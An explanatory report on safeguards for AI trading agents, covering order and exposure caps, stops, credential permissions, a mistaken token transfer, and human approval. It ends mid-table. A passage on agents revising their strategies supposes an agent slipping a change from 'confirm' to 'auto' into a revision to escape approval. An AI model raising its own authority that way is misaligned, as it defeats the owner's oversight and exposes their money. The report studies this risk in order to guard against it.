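Letting the model's confidence set the order size is riskier than using a fixed size. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed archived bets by Raven-Agent, their agent for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Flat $10 bets on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked. Bets proportional to the apparent advantage lost 55.5%, because they put the most money on forecasts that were confidently wrong. The full system, which filtered out weak bets and then sized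 the rest under fixed limits, gained 15.9%. That gain comes from only 42 bets, some of them unresolved, so it isn't good evidence that the system makes money. The larger loss from proportional bets than from flat ones is a better reason to cap order size, whatever the model's confidence.

### Two orders at the same moment

An exposure cap can fail even when every calculation is correct. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent already holds $800 in positions. The agent sends two $200 orders almost simultaneously. The code adds each order separately to the same $800 and gets $1,000, so both pass. When they fill, the agent holds $1,200 in positions.

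To prevent this, the check must reserve the money when it approves an order. Approving the first order raises the amount in use to $1,000, so the second order fails. The comparison and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step, or the second order can still be approved between them.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with agents that shared a budget for calls to AI models. When the software checked the budget and recorded the spending in separate steps, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. With a properly locked counter, they overspent in none of 30. The budget covered model calls, not trades, but the same race condition can occur with any shared limit. Zhang reports that a review caught a similar flaw in AllPath before release. The flaw could have executed one order twice.

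The software also has to release reserved money that an order doesn't spend. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, reserves the maximum an operation could use, then replaces that figure with actual use. It releases the reservation if the operation definitely never started, and counts the full maximum if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. If a $200 order buys only $120 of shares before the user cancels the rest, this would free $80. If the connection drops before the broker replies, all $200 should stay reserved until the software finds out what happened.

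AllPath once recorded orders as submitted when the broker had returned a success code without an order number. Five rules that could each fire only once were used up on trades that never took place. Zhang found the problem by reading the system's journal, and AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. The opposite mistake, resending an order that had gone through, would double the position. STEWARD records each order before sending it so that it can compare its list with the broker's after a crash.

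Exposure limits should also group assets that are likely to fall together. $100 positions in ten chip companies stay within a $100 limit per company, but together they are a $1,000 bet on one industry. STEWARD caps each sector at 40% of the account, and Raven-Agent caps the total across all contracts on the same event.

### When the price jumps past the stop

A stop order determines when the agent starts to sell, but not the price it gets. Suppose a user has $333 in a stock that costs $100 a share, with a stop 10% lower at $90. The stock closes at $92, the company announces bad news overnight, and trading opens at $70. The stop order triggers immediately and sells at about $70, so the user loses about $100 instead of the planned $33. Adding a limit price of $90 would prevent the sale at $70, but the user would still own the stock if it kept falling.

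Daily loss limits have the same weakness. STEWARD stops buying after a 3% loss in one day, but it allows a single stock to make up 20% of the account. If that stock halves overnight, the account loses 10% before any check can run, and only the size of the holding limits the loss.

The protection a loss limit gives also depends on which losses the code counts. Hummingbot's *Trading Agents Standard*, the specification that Condor follows, counts only realised losses, those on closed positions. An agent with a daily limit of $50 could therefore hold an open position that is $300 down and still pass. A daily limit also resets each day, so an account that loses 5% a day for ten days has about 60% left. A drawdown stop that includes open positions covers both cases, although a sudden price jump can still push losses past it.

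Despite these gaps, placing an exit order when the position opens is much better than leaving the exit to the model. Barton and colleagues replayed DXAP's closed positions with a fixed bracket, a pair of orders that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Compared with the agents' own exits, the bracket improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position (plausible range 21 to 57), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without those positions, the bracket still improved results by about 17 basis points.

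The paper-trading accounts had no slippage, so the replay probably overstates how much a 2% stop would save in a real market. None of the 16 exit rules the laboratory tried made the fleet profitable, although 11 of them clearly beat the agents' own exits.

The bigger problem was that protective orders were often missing. In one 48-hour window, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had none, because the software had hit a quota on triggers and didn't retry. Barton and colleagues want a single order that both opens a position and sets its protection. STEWARD comes close by rejecting any purchase without a stop price and placing the stop as soon as the purchase fills. Where a broker doesn't support a combined order, the software should sell the new position if it can't place the stop.

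### A full set of rules in one system

STEWARD is also useful because its researchers tested a whole set of rules together. Code rejects any purchase that would:

- spend more cash than the account holds
- raise one position above 20% of the account
- raise one sector above 40%
- raise total exposure above 90%
- open a position without a stop
- follow a loss of 3% or more that day

Another model then reviews the purchases that pass. It can reject or shrink them but can't approve anything the code has blocked. If it fails to give a valid answer, the software rejects the whole plan. Every 30 minutes, a separate program that doesn't use a model checks the day's loss. If the loss reaches 3%, the program cancels pending purchases and sells everything.

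Feng and colleagues ran STEWARD on a $100,000 paper account for 102 trading days in 2026. A fund of semiconductor stocks fell 24.6% in June and July, while the account lost only 0.3%. The agents had already sold their semiconductor stocks in May, and the 3% rule never triggered a sale, so the small loss doesn't show that the rules worked.

A simulation on prices from 2015 to 2026 tested different combinations of rules without the models. Each week, it bought the ten stocks with the strongest recent gains.

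| Rules in force | Largest drawdown | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 61% |
| Stops only | 61% | 58% |
| All except the 3% daily rule | 60% | 50% |
| All except stops | 36% | 40% |
| All | 33% | 41% |

Stops alone did not reduce the largest drawdown, while removing the 3% rule from the full set almost doubled it. The second result is surprising because the 3% rule sold at the close and bought back the next morning in the simulation, so it avoided only the overnight moves after bad days. It may depend on a few episodes in this particular history. The returns are also unrealistically high because the simulation used a list of stocks from 2026, which favours companies that had done well, so the rows are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

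The rules did help more generally. When the simulation bought stocks at random, they reduced the median largest drawdown from 37% to 28% over 50 runs, but they also lowered the annual return from 17% to 14%. They did not always prevent large losses. With all of them in force, the strategy of buying recent winners still lost 27% in the 2026 semiconductor fall.

### Losses that a size cap doesn't limit

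In a cash account that only buys shares, a $200 cap on an order also limits its loss to $200. The cap doesn't limit the loss to $200 when an order sells a put option, because the seller must buy 100 shares at a fixed price if the option's owner chooses to sell them.

Wang and Saxena describe a trade that sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another with a strike price of $95, for a net payment of $100 to the user. If the stock becomes worthless, the user has to buy 100 shares for $10,000 but can sell them for $9,500, so the loss is $400 after counting the initial $100. If the agent leaves out the $95 put to save money, the loss is $9,900, even though the order is still for one contract and still bets that the stock won't fall.

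Selling a call option without owning the shares can lose an unlimited amount, because the seller must deliver the shares at a fixed price however high the market price goes. Of the 26 systems that Wang and Saxena examined, 13 can reach an unlimited loss this way, including four that cap order size. A system can prevent this by calculating the largest possible loss on the whole order before submitting it, and rejecting the order if that loss is unlimited or too large. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders run this check.

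Wang and Saxena also recommend calculating the loss on each part of a trade separately, since one part may fill without the other. AllPath had a related problem when a program it depended on went missing. AllPath had already sold its shares in one position, but it failed 18 times over two and a half hours to close the accompanying options.

### Orders that reduce risk

Size caps are meant to limit new risk, so they can do harm when code applies them to orders that reduce a position. Suppose a user allows orders of up to $200 and four trades a day. A holding that has grown to $1,000 takes five orders to sell, so the agent has to keep the last $200 overnight. An exposure cap can do more harm by blocking a sale entirely. If rising prices lift the agent's positions to $1,200 against a cap of $1,000, badly written code might add a $200 sale to the total, get $1,400 and reject the order, even though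 the sale would have brought the total down to $1,000.

AllPath never applies its value caps to orders that close an option position. Zhang explains that a check that can trap the user in a position is itself a hazard. AllPath's daily trade limit still applies to these orders, so an agent that has used up its trades could be unable to exit.

Loss limits also need to allow orders that close positions. After a large drawdown, Raven-Agent blocks only new positions, and STEWARD's purchase rules don't block sales. Condor has no such exception. It doesn't call the model after a breach, so open positions depend on exit orders already in place.

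Not every sale reduces risk. Selling $500 of a stock when the account holds $300 leaves a $200 bet that the price will fall. In the options example, selling the $95 put looks like closing a position but raises the largest possible loss from $400 to $9,900. A safer rule is to waive the size caps only if the order reduces the largest possible loss. Exits also need a looser slippage limit than purchases, because a 1% tolerance could block every attempt to sell during a crash.

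### Wording and training as alternatives

Telling the model about these limits is simpler than checking them in code, but the model may not follow them. In DXAP, requiring agents to calculate their distance from liquidation didn't change their position sizes. Wang and colleagues report a similar result from Prediction Arena, a test in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. The only risk limits that held were the two in code, a cap of 15% of the account in any one market and a check that the agent had enough money.

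In some systems, a model writes the checks. Xia and colleagues point out that this brings the model's variability back into the part of the system that is supposed to be free of it. The danger is smaller if the model writes the checks only once and the user approves the numbers in them.

A statistical model can still be a useful extra check. Barton and colleagues trained one to read DXAP orders before submission and flag the riskiest 10%. It caught 71 of the 205 positions that later ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a simpler method based on ordinary market and account data. About 89% of the orders it flagged did not end in liquidation, so a flag is a better reason to reduce an order than to reject it. The model missed nearly two-thirds of the liquidations, far too many for it to replace a leverage cap.

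Another approach is to train the limits into the trading program. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to divide money among ten funds each day under six rules that changed with market conditions. For example, shares had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. At each training step, the researchers sampled eight possible portfolios from the network, estimated how likely they were to satisfy the rules, and adjusted the network to make this more likely.

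They then tested it on prices from 2021 to May 2026, with no code to correct its choices. It broke the rules on 4.8% of days, compared with 96% to 98% for networks trained only to earn returns. Those networks' training didn't teach them the rules, so a fairer comparison is with a network trained with a penalty for each violation, which broke the rules on 33.4% of days.

The network still broke the rules on 4.8% of trading days, or about one in 21. These failures were concentrated in crises, when it broke the rules on about a quarter of the 97 days. A simple program that looked up the rules each day and chose a portfolio within them never broke one. It also earned a higher total return, 58.1% compared with the network's 39.8%.

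Yıldız and colleagues call a runtime check "non-negotiable" for real use. They see training as a way to leave the check less to correct, and this seems right. If an agent keeps proposing forbidden trades, the check has to reject or change so many of them that the user ends up with a portfolio that neither they nor the agent chose. An agent that usually stays within the limits avoids this, and the check catches the remaining mistakes. But training can't easily keep up with limits that users write themselves. The network learned one set of rules over 1.5 million training steps, but a user who lowers a cap from $333 to $200 expects the new cap to apply to the next order.

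## Limits set by the account and the trading venue

Pre-trade checks usually run in the agent's own software, so they stop working if that software fails. At Hygentra, one configuration flag switched off the automatic exits for nearly two weeks. Brokers, exchanges and smart contracts can enforce some limits themselves, and those limits still hold when the agent's code is broken.

### A separate account

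The simplest of these limits is to give the agent its own account with only a little money in it. A Robinhood agent can place trades only in the customer's dedicated agentic account. If a customer has $80,000 at Robinhood and moves $1,000 into that account, the agent can't sell anything in the other accounts, whatever mistake it makes.

The customer's privacy gets much less protection. An outside agent can read data from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history. Moving only $1,000 into the agent's account limits the trading loss, but the agent can still see the whole $80,000. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, once the customer shares this data with an AI provider, it leaves Robinhood's security environment and the provider's terms apply. The customer could keep their other holdings private from the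 agent by opening its account at a broker where they hold nothing else.

Robinhood has more control over the data when it hosts the agent. In *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that the company has signed agreements under which the AI laboratories keep none of the data.

### When the deposit is the maximum loss

Whether a user can lose more than they deposited depends on what the account is allowed to do. The table shows the worst case for a user who deposits $1,000.

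| What the account allows | Most the user can lose | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares or crypto with cash | $1,000 | The price falls to zero |
| Buying options with cash | $1,000 | The options expire worthless |
| Writing (selling) options fully backed by cash or shares in the account | Up to $1,000 | The price moves against the option and uses up the backing |
| Buying shares partly with a loan | More than $1,000 | The shares become worth less than the loan |
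| Futures | More than $1,000 | The price jumps before the broker can close the position |
| Writing call options without owning the shares | No limit | The price keeps rising |

Buying with a loan from the broker is called trading on margin. Suppose a user deposits $1,000, borrows another $1,000 and buys $2,000 of shares. If the price falls by 60% overnight, the shares are worth $800. The user has lost the whole deposit and still owes the broker $200 plus interest. A broker normally sells the shares before this happens, but it can't do so while the market is closed. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* includes a warning that margin customers can lose more than their initial capital and must still repay the loan.

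Letting an agent buy options as well as shares can make an account far riskier without changing its maximum loss, because options are much more likely to lose their entire value. Suppose a stock costs $100 and the agent spends the full $1,000 on options to buy 1,000 shares at $105. If the stock is at $104 when the options expire, they are worthless and the user has lost everything. The same $1,000 in shares would have gained $40.

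Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at the May launch. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that they can now place orders for long equities, options and crypto. They can't yet trade futures or place multi-leg options orders, which combine several options in one trade. It's unclear from Finder's description whether an agent can write a single option.

It is also unclear whether a Robinhood agent can trade with borrowed money. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* quotes a company post saying that agents use "only the funds you deposit." But Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release version for employees testing the hosted agent, provides for agentic accounts with margin and warns that losses can exceed the initial investment. The company may have changed this before release. A separate account isn't necessarily a cash account, so customers should check the account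 type.

Interactive Brokers' rules are easier to rely on because its autonomous agents can't use margin accounts. According to the broker's *Options Levels 1-4*, customers with cash accounts must pay in full for any option they buy and can't get the highest permission level, which is required for trades such as the short straddle, in which the customer writes both a call and a put on the same stock. If an agent submits such a trade from a cash account, the broker should reject it.

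The maximum loss can also change after the user funds the account. 卜 reports that Robinhood plans to offer perpetual futures on Bitcoin and ETH with up to 10x leverage. If the company later opens these to agents, a price fall of less than 10% could wipe out the money behind a position. Even in a cash account, the limit covers only the money in the account at the time. A user who refills a $1,000 account three times can lose $4,000.

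### What the agent's credentials allow

An agent needs a credential to trade, usually a secret key or login that the broker or blockchain accepts as permission to act. The safest credential grants as few permissions as possible, because faulty software or a thief who copies the key can use all of them.

In DX Terminal Pro, the vault contract gave the agent's side an operator role that could swap tokens. Barton and colleagues report that the operator couldn't withdraw funds, change the settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call other contracts. The contract would have rejected an attempt by the agent to send a user's ETH to a stranger.

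The operator could still lose the money by trading badly, and how fast depended on the user's caps on trade size and slippage. At the tightest settings (5% trade size and 0.10% slippage), an agent with $1,000 could spend $50 on its first trade and lose about 5 cents to slippage, plus $1.15 in fees. At the loosest (100% and 50%), buying and then selling once could leave about $239 of the $1,000 after slippage and fees.

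Even at the loosest settings, the agent couldn't borrow, send money out of the vault, or trade tokens outside the approved list of 12. These limits protected well against theft but very little against loss. The token list was important for preventing theft because, without it, someone who gained control of the agent could have created a worthless token, made the agent buy it, and collected the ETH without needing permission to withdraw.

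The size and slippage caps may have been less secure than the ban on withdrawals. The contract's documentation lists them, but Barton and colleagues describe them as backend constraints, and the laboratory's own software checked them before submission. If that software had failed, the contract might not have stopped an oversized trade.

On Hyperliquid, the exchange where DXAP traded, a user can create an agent wallet, a key that signs trades without the user approving each one. According to *Agent wallet & Smart account*, Hyperswap's documentation for a trading interface that uses these wallets, only the main account can withdraw funds. This restriction is similar to DX's operator role, but Hyperliquid also offers leverage, so an agent with such a key could still lose the money through liquidation.

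Wallets for agents on the TON blockchain give the agent much more freedom. According to TON, the agent's operator key can sign and send transactions from the wallet, while the owner can withdraw the money or replace the key. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* warns owners to fund these wallets only with amounts the agent is allowed to risk. This is good advice because the wallet's balance may be the only limit on the loss.

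Some contracts let the agent spend up to a cap. ZeroQuant's *PermissionManagerV2 Contract* describes a permission that expires on a set date and has dollar limits per transaction and per day. The user can also limit position size, slippage and leverage, and choose which operations the agent can perform. A vault from the Somnia blockchain has a daily spending limit of between 0.01 and 100 tokens, but the agent's own address can make withdrawals. With the limit at 100, a faulty agent could therefore empty a vault of 1,000 tokens in ten days. A user who checked the vault during that time could notice the losses before it was empty.

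Polygon limits the types of transactions an agent can make. When creating the wallet, the user decides whether the agent can use lending services. If the user leaves out this permission, any attempt to deposit money with a lender fails before funds move.

A broker can restrict an agent by leaving a function out of the connection. The June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for reading account data and for simulating, placing and cancelling orders, but none for withdrawing or transferring money. Robinhood has added more tools since then, but Finder reports that agents still can't transfer, stake or lend crypto. Customers who use the hosted agents can reportedly also cap the size of each trade.

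If a credential permits too much and the provider offers no narrower one, the user can withhold the credential from the agent. *mandate*, by the developer wjatx, describes an agent that traded options on a $100,000 paper account without holding the broker's key. The agent sent each request to a separate program, which passed on only approved order types within dollar caps. This arrangement is weaker than a limit at the broker, because anyone who controls the user's computer can change the program. It also adds another part that can fail. On 31 August, the connection to the broker went down for 90 minutes, and neither the agent nor the program that handled its exits could trade. The account lost 14.5% in a week, although every position stayed within its caps.

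### The agent that gave away its tokens

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger but sent 52 million tokens. News reports commonly valued them at about $250,000. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, later published a detailed account of what went wrong.

Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash also told it in a post to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a cryptocurrency named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who asked for money.

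In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash writes that the trouble began with a crash. One of the agent's tool calls had a name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed, and the provider then rejected every request in that session. The software normally prompted the agent to save important facts before its memory filled up, but the crash bypassed this step. Pashpashpash had to start a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations.

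From these, the agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. A user on X then asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance. It assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000. Pash's account is more convincing because the agent sent its entire holding. An agent that mistook its whole balance for the amount it had bought would always do that, whereas a misplaced decimal point would do it only if the intended tip happened to be exactly a thousandth of the balance.

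According to Pash, the agent correctly interpreted the user as wanting about $320 but had the wrong figure for how many tokens it owned, so a more carefully worded strategy would probably not have helped. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both describe the error as a misread instruction, which is not quite right.

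The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. Pash puts it at about $450,000 and the OECD at $441,000, while the agent estimated about $250,000. These figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but nobody could have sold that many tokens at that price. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes for around $40,000.

All but the last of these estimates are several times the $50,000 that Pash put in. A separate wallet limited how much of Pash's own money the agent could lose, but strangers could add any amount to it. A user who relies on a small balance for safety has to keep moving any surplus out of the agent's reach.

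The table compares what different permissions would have done, using $500 as an example of a cap.

| Permission | The $320 tip | The transfer of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Trading only, no transfers | Blocked | Blocked |
| An operator key that can send any transaction | Allowed | Allowed |
| A list of approved assets that includes LOBSTAR | Allowed | Allowed |
| A cap of $500 on each transfer | Allowed | Blocked |
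| A separate tipping wallet holding $500 | Allowed | Loss of at most $500 |

A ban on transfers would suit an ordinary trading agent, which has no reason to send assets to anyone. Pash wanted this agent to give money away, so the wallet's contract needed to cap each transfer instead. To enforce a cap in dollars, the contract would also need a reliable price for LOBSTAR. For a token only a few days old, a cap on the number of tokens would be simpler, although the user would have to adjust it as the price changed. A daily cap would also help, because an agent with the same false belief could send $500 again and again.

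### Approved assets can still be dangerous

Most platforms also restrict which assets an agent can trade. An allowlist blocks anything the user or the platform hasn't approved, but approval doesn't make an asset safe. All 12 tokens in Terminal Pro were on the allowlist, even though the laboratory announced at launch that only one would survive the 21 days (DXRG, 2026). The rush into FEET and the wave of POOPCOIN sales both involved approved tokens.

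An approved asset is especially risky if few people trade it, because one trader can then move its price. Many crypto tokens trade against a pool, a contract that holds both the token and another currency. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay constant, so each purchase of the token raises its price. Suppose a pool holds 20,000 tokens and $20,000, and a trader knows that an agent is about to buy. Ignoring fees, the trader could do the following.

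| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20,000 | 20,000 | $1.00 |
| The trader buys with $10,000 | $30,000 | 13,333 | $2.25 |
| The agent buys with $1,000 | $31,000 | 12,903 | $2.40 |
| The trader sells everything | $20,440 | 19,570 | $1.04 |

The agent now has 430 tokens, which it can sell for about $440. It has lost $560, and the trader has gained the same amount. The allowlist didn't block the purchase, because the token was on it. A slippage limit might not have blocked it either. If the agent's software looked up the price after the trader's purchase, the quoted price was $2.25 per token and the agent paid an average of about $2.33, only 3.3% more.

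In a pool with $20 million on each side, the trader's $10,000 would have raised the price by only about 0.1%. An allowlist should therefore set a minimum trading volume for each asset, and the platform should regularly check that assets still meet it, since trading can fall sharply after approval. Stock markets have some similar rules. Robinhood's *Options trading FAQ* explains that stocks with low prices, trading volumes or market values may not have options.

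### Order types, price bands and halts

A broker can also restrict how an agent trades an approved asset. Robinhood's *Market order for options* explains that the company may block a market order if the option has few open contracts, if no price is available or if the order exceeds a size limit. These rules help prevent market orders in thinly traded options from filling at terrible prices, but they could also stop an agent from selling quickly. An agent that bought an option when it had many open contracts might later have to sell it with a limit order, which may never fill.

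US stock exchanges also use price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average price. For large companies during most of the trading day, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. So if such a stock is trading around $100, an agent's market order can't fill at $70 a few seconds later. The band moves with the average, though, so the stock can still fall to $70 over an afternoon, and the band doesn't cap the agent's loss for the day. The bands are designed for the regular trading day, so agents that trade overnight can't rely on them.

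If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Exchanges can also halt a stock for longer while a company announces important news. A halt gives people time to react and stops a faulty agent from buying more, but it also prevents a working agent from selling, so the price can jump past a stop order just as it can overnight. An agent's software needs to detect a halt and keep counting the position as open, since an order to sell doesn't reduce the user's risk until it fills.

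## Human approval, strategy changes and stopping an agent

Price bands and order caps can block a trade without anyone deciding whether it was a good idea. A person can make that judgment, but only if they see the order in time and understand it. Brokers differ widely in how often they ask users to approve orders.

### From every order to none

*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) compares seven US brokers that let AI agents work in funded accounts. TradeStation holds every order until the customer approves it. Public has the customer approve a strategy once, then trades on it without asking again or giving advance warning. PolicyLayer sells a middle option, a service that checks an agent's orders before they reach Robinhood and can send only the large ones to the user for approval.

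| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Reads a message and decides whether to trade | AllPath's "notify" rules |
| Approve each order | Accepts or rejects every order | TradeStation, Interactive Brokers' standard connection |
| Approve large orders | Reviews only orders above a set size | PolicyLayer |
| Approve the strategy | Accepts the rules but not each trade | Public's recurring strategies |
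| No approval | Sets criteria and checks trades afterwards | Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading |

Robinhood turns approvals on by default for the agents it hosts, but customers can switch them off. For outside agents, Inskip found that the approval setting was off by default and not yet available to everyone. Robinhood also sends a notification after each trade, which helps the customer catch a repeated mistake but can't prevent the first one.

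Interactive Brokers makes clients qualify before an agent can trade without approval. In October, its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* listed the requirement as at least ten approved trades of $100 or more over two weeks. By December, clients could qualify by passing a 12-question quiz instead. The quiz is more convenient, but it tests only the client. Someone who passes can let an agent trade alone without having seen how it behaves in supervised trades.

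Some confirmation steps don't involve a person. At tastytrade, the agent must simulate an order and then submit a matching code within 60 seconds. This stops an agent from previewing one share and ordering a thousand. But the agent both requests and uses the code, so it can complete the process unattended.

If the user reviews only orders above $500, the agent can buy $2,000 of a stock in four $500 orders without asking. The software should therefore check the day's total purchases as well as the size of each order.

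### The cost of waiting for a person

In a note that Zhang reproduces, AllPath's agent wrote that waiting for approval usually delayed its trades by 20 to 120 minutes. Because of these delays, a rule to take profits on Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, and a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. These differences are small, but a two-hour delay in exiting a position during a crash could cost far more.

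Approving each order also takes attention. At Terminal Pro's highest activity setting, agents made about 48 trades a day, or one every half hour. Nobody could carefully review that many for long. AllPath sent its operator only 12 stock orders in seven weeks, and the operator approved 11. Approving each order suits an agent that trades a few times a month, but a faster one needs hard limits and human approval of its strategy.

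The best compromise is usually to require approval for purchases but let exits run automatically once the user has agreed to the exit rule. This is because a missed exit leaves the user with a loss that can keep growing, while a missed purchase only forgoes a possible gain.

### What an approval screen has to show

By the time a user opens an approval request, the reason for the trade may no longer apply. AllPath's sample screen shows an order to buy $2,000 of AMD shares under a rule that triggers below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule triggered but is now $164.15, so the dip is over and the user would pay 6.2% more. The stock is down 1.9% on the day, so a user who saw only the daily change could think it was still a good time to buy.

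The screen also shows the rule, the estimated number of shares (about 12.18) and whether the market is open. If it's closed, the order will fill at the next opening price, which nobody knows yet. This matters for any request that can wait a long time, such as Inskip's draft order at Interactive Brokers, which was valid for seven days.

Current prices aren't enough to judge a complicated trade. Inskip expected an oil fund to reach $140 within two weeks and asked Claude to draft an options trade. Claude chose options that expired a week later than the alternative, partly because they gave "an extra week of time for the same cost." But if the fund had reached $140 on 13 August, as the earlier options were about to expire, the earlier options would have been worth about $8.30 a share and the later ones only about $6.30. The extra week would help only if the price rose later than Inskip expected.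 An experienced options trader noticed this, but many customers would have approved the order.

### Letting an agent rewrite its strategy

Approving a strategy offers less protection if the agent can change it later. AllPath's agent reviews its trades every night and can propose changes to its strategy files. During this review, it can look things up and update its notes, but it has no tools for placing orders or approving proposals. Zhang, the system's operator and the study's first author, tried two ways of handling the proposals.

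From 11 to 27 August, every proposal needed the operator's approval. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, code applied the nightly proposals automatically if they passed its checks. Changes that the agent drafted in chat with the operator still needed approval.

| Where the change came from | Who approved it | Proposed | Applied | Rejected | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
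| Nightly review, first period | Code, then the operator | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, second period | Code only | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, second period | Code, then the operator | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

One of the four approved proposals corrected a mix-up between 12% and 1,200% in the position limits. It also removed a rule for buying more Nvidia shares as the price rose, because a purchase under that rule had raised the average cost by 2.4%.

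The two rejected proposals followed price rises in TSMC and Nvidia, which had left the buying prices in the agent's rules for dips far below the market. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price and, for Nvidia, raising the limits on position size. Both proposals passed every check in the code, but the code could not assess competing views of the chip industry. The operator rejected them because they believed that chip stocks move in cycles and that the price would come back down. The operator may have been wrong, and Zhang doesn't report what the rejected purchases would have earned. The system recorded the decisions when they were made, but the operator explained the vetoes from memory.

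Human approval made this process much slower. The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on each of the six proposals, ranging from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours over a weekend. In the second period, the software applied each change within about two minutes.

Before making each of the 56 automatic changes, the code checked that the proposal changed only the permitted parts of the file, that its version number was higher, and that the file hadn't changed since the agent wrote the proposal. These checks didn't assess whether the change was a good one, so a proposal to move a stop from 10% below the current price to 60% below could pass all of them. Among the automatic changes to selling prices, four moved a stop closer to the market price and five moved one further away.

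The check for a changed file prevents one approval from silently undoing another. Suppose a strategy has a stop at $140 and the user approves a proposal to raise it to $150. An older proposal for a different rule may still contain the $140 stop, so approving it would bring back the old stop. A reviewer found this flaw before release, and AllPath now refuses to apply a proposal written from an outdated file.

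### Rules that the operator later removed

The agent added 19 rules during the automatic period, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after they were added (range one to 17). Four of the removals involved the same options exit rule, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. The 11 removals therefore reflect at most eight different decisions.

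Zhang correctly concludes that human oversight moved later instead of disappearing, but the delay matters a lot when the agent is trading real money. A rule can trigger many times in eight days, and removing it doesn't reverse its trades. Zhang doesn't report whether any of the 11 rules traded before the operator removed them. The operator may also have removed some for reasons other than poor quality, such as simplifying a strategy.

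The two periods can't show which policy is safer. The market changed between them, six proposals are too few to estimate how often a person would object, and the record covers only one operator over seven and a half weeks. No real money was at risk, and 24 of the 56 automatic changes were in an account that only mirrored the operator's real holdings and couldn't send orders. A person who stood to lose their savings might have checked the changes sooner, or rejected more of them out of nervousness.

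A sensible middle course is to apply a change automatically only if it can't increase risk, as when it lowers a limit on position size. New buying rules, higher limits and wider stops should wait for the user's approval. Code can sort most changes this way by comparing the old and new numbers. Both proposals that the operator rejected would have needed approval under this policy.

### Keeping the agent from raising its own authority

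AllPath never lets a revision change the authorization or status field in a strategy file. If the agent could edit the authorization field, it could propose changing "confirm" to "auto" as part of a longer revision. In the second period, the software would have applied that change within two minutes, and the strategy's later trades might no longer have needed approval.

The agent also can't change the system's caps on order value, its credentials or the choice of model. But it can change the amounts and position limits inside its rules, as it tried to do with Nvidia. An agent with fixed authority can therefore still change how much risk it takes.

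STEWARD restricts self-revision more tightly. Feng and colleagues let a model propose additions to the agents' prompts once a quarter, and code applies the ones that pass its checks. The model can't propose changes to the two agents that review risk and existing positions, because the required format has no way to name them. The limits on position size, sector exposure and daily losses are in code that no prompt can change. A bad addition could still make STEWARD choose worse stocks, but it couldn't raise the 20% limit on a single position.

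AllPath also stops making changes automatically if the account falls far enough below its peak. New changes then need the operator's approval again until a person resets the system. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard hasn't been tested in practice.

### When every screen looks normal

Some of AllPath's worst problems occurred without a bad order or a bad change. The four unmonitored "draft" strategies looked normal on every screen. The operator eventually noticed the problem, which neither the risk checks nor the approval queue could catch because the strategies produced no orders.

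The agent also could not have fixed this itself, because the status field is frozen and only a person can activate a strategy. That rule is still right, since an agent that could switch monitoring on could probably switch it off too. AllPath responded by adding a permanent "not monitored" label to such strategies and showing how long ago the last price check ran.

In another case, the agent submitted an order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and the order appeared as already filled. It did not fill until 09:34 on Tuesday, so the operator was mistaken about the state of the account for 17 hours. A user who believes a sale has gone through has no reason to watch the price overnight. AllPath now displays submission and fill times separately.

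Zhang lists 20 defects and incidents. Six appeared in live operation, code review caught 13 before release, and the other entry is the decision to freeze the two fields. None of the six live problems would have appeared in a backtest, because they came from the connections between the software, the broker and the operator. They are useful warnings for other systems, but one small deployment can't show how common they are.

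### Five ways to stop

Stopping the agent, canceling its open orders and closing its positions are separate steps, though users often expect a stop button to do all three.

| Action | New orders from the agent | Orders already sent | Open positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Stop | May still fill | Stay open |
| Disconnect it from the broker | Stop | May still fill | Stay open |
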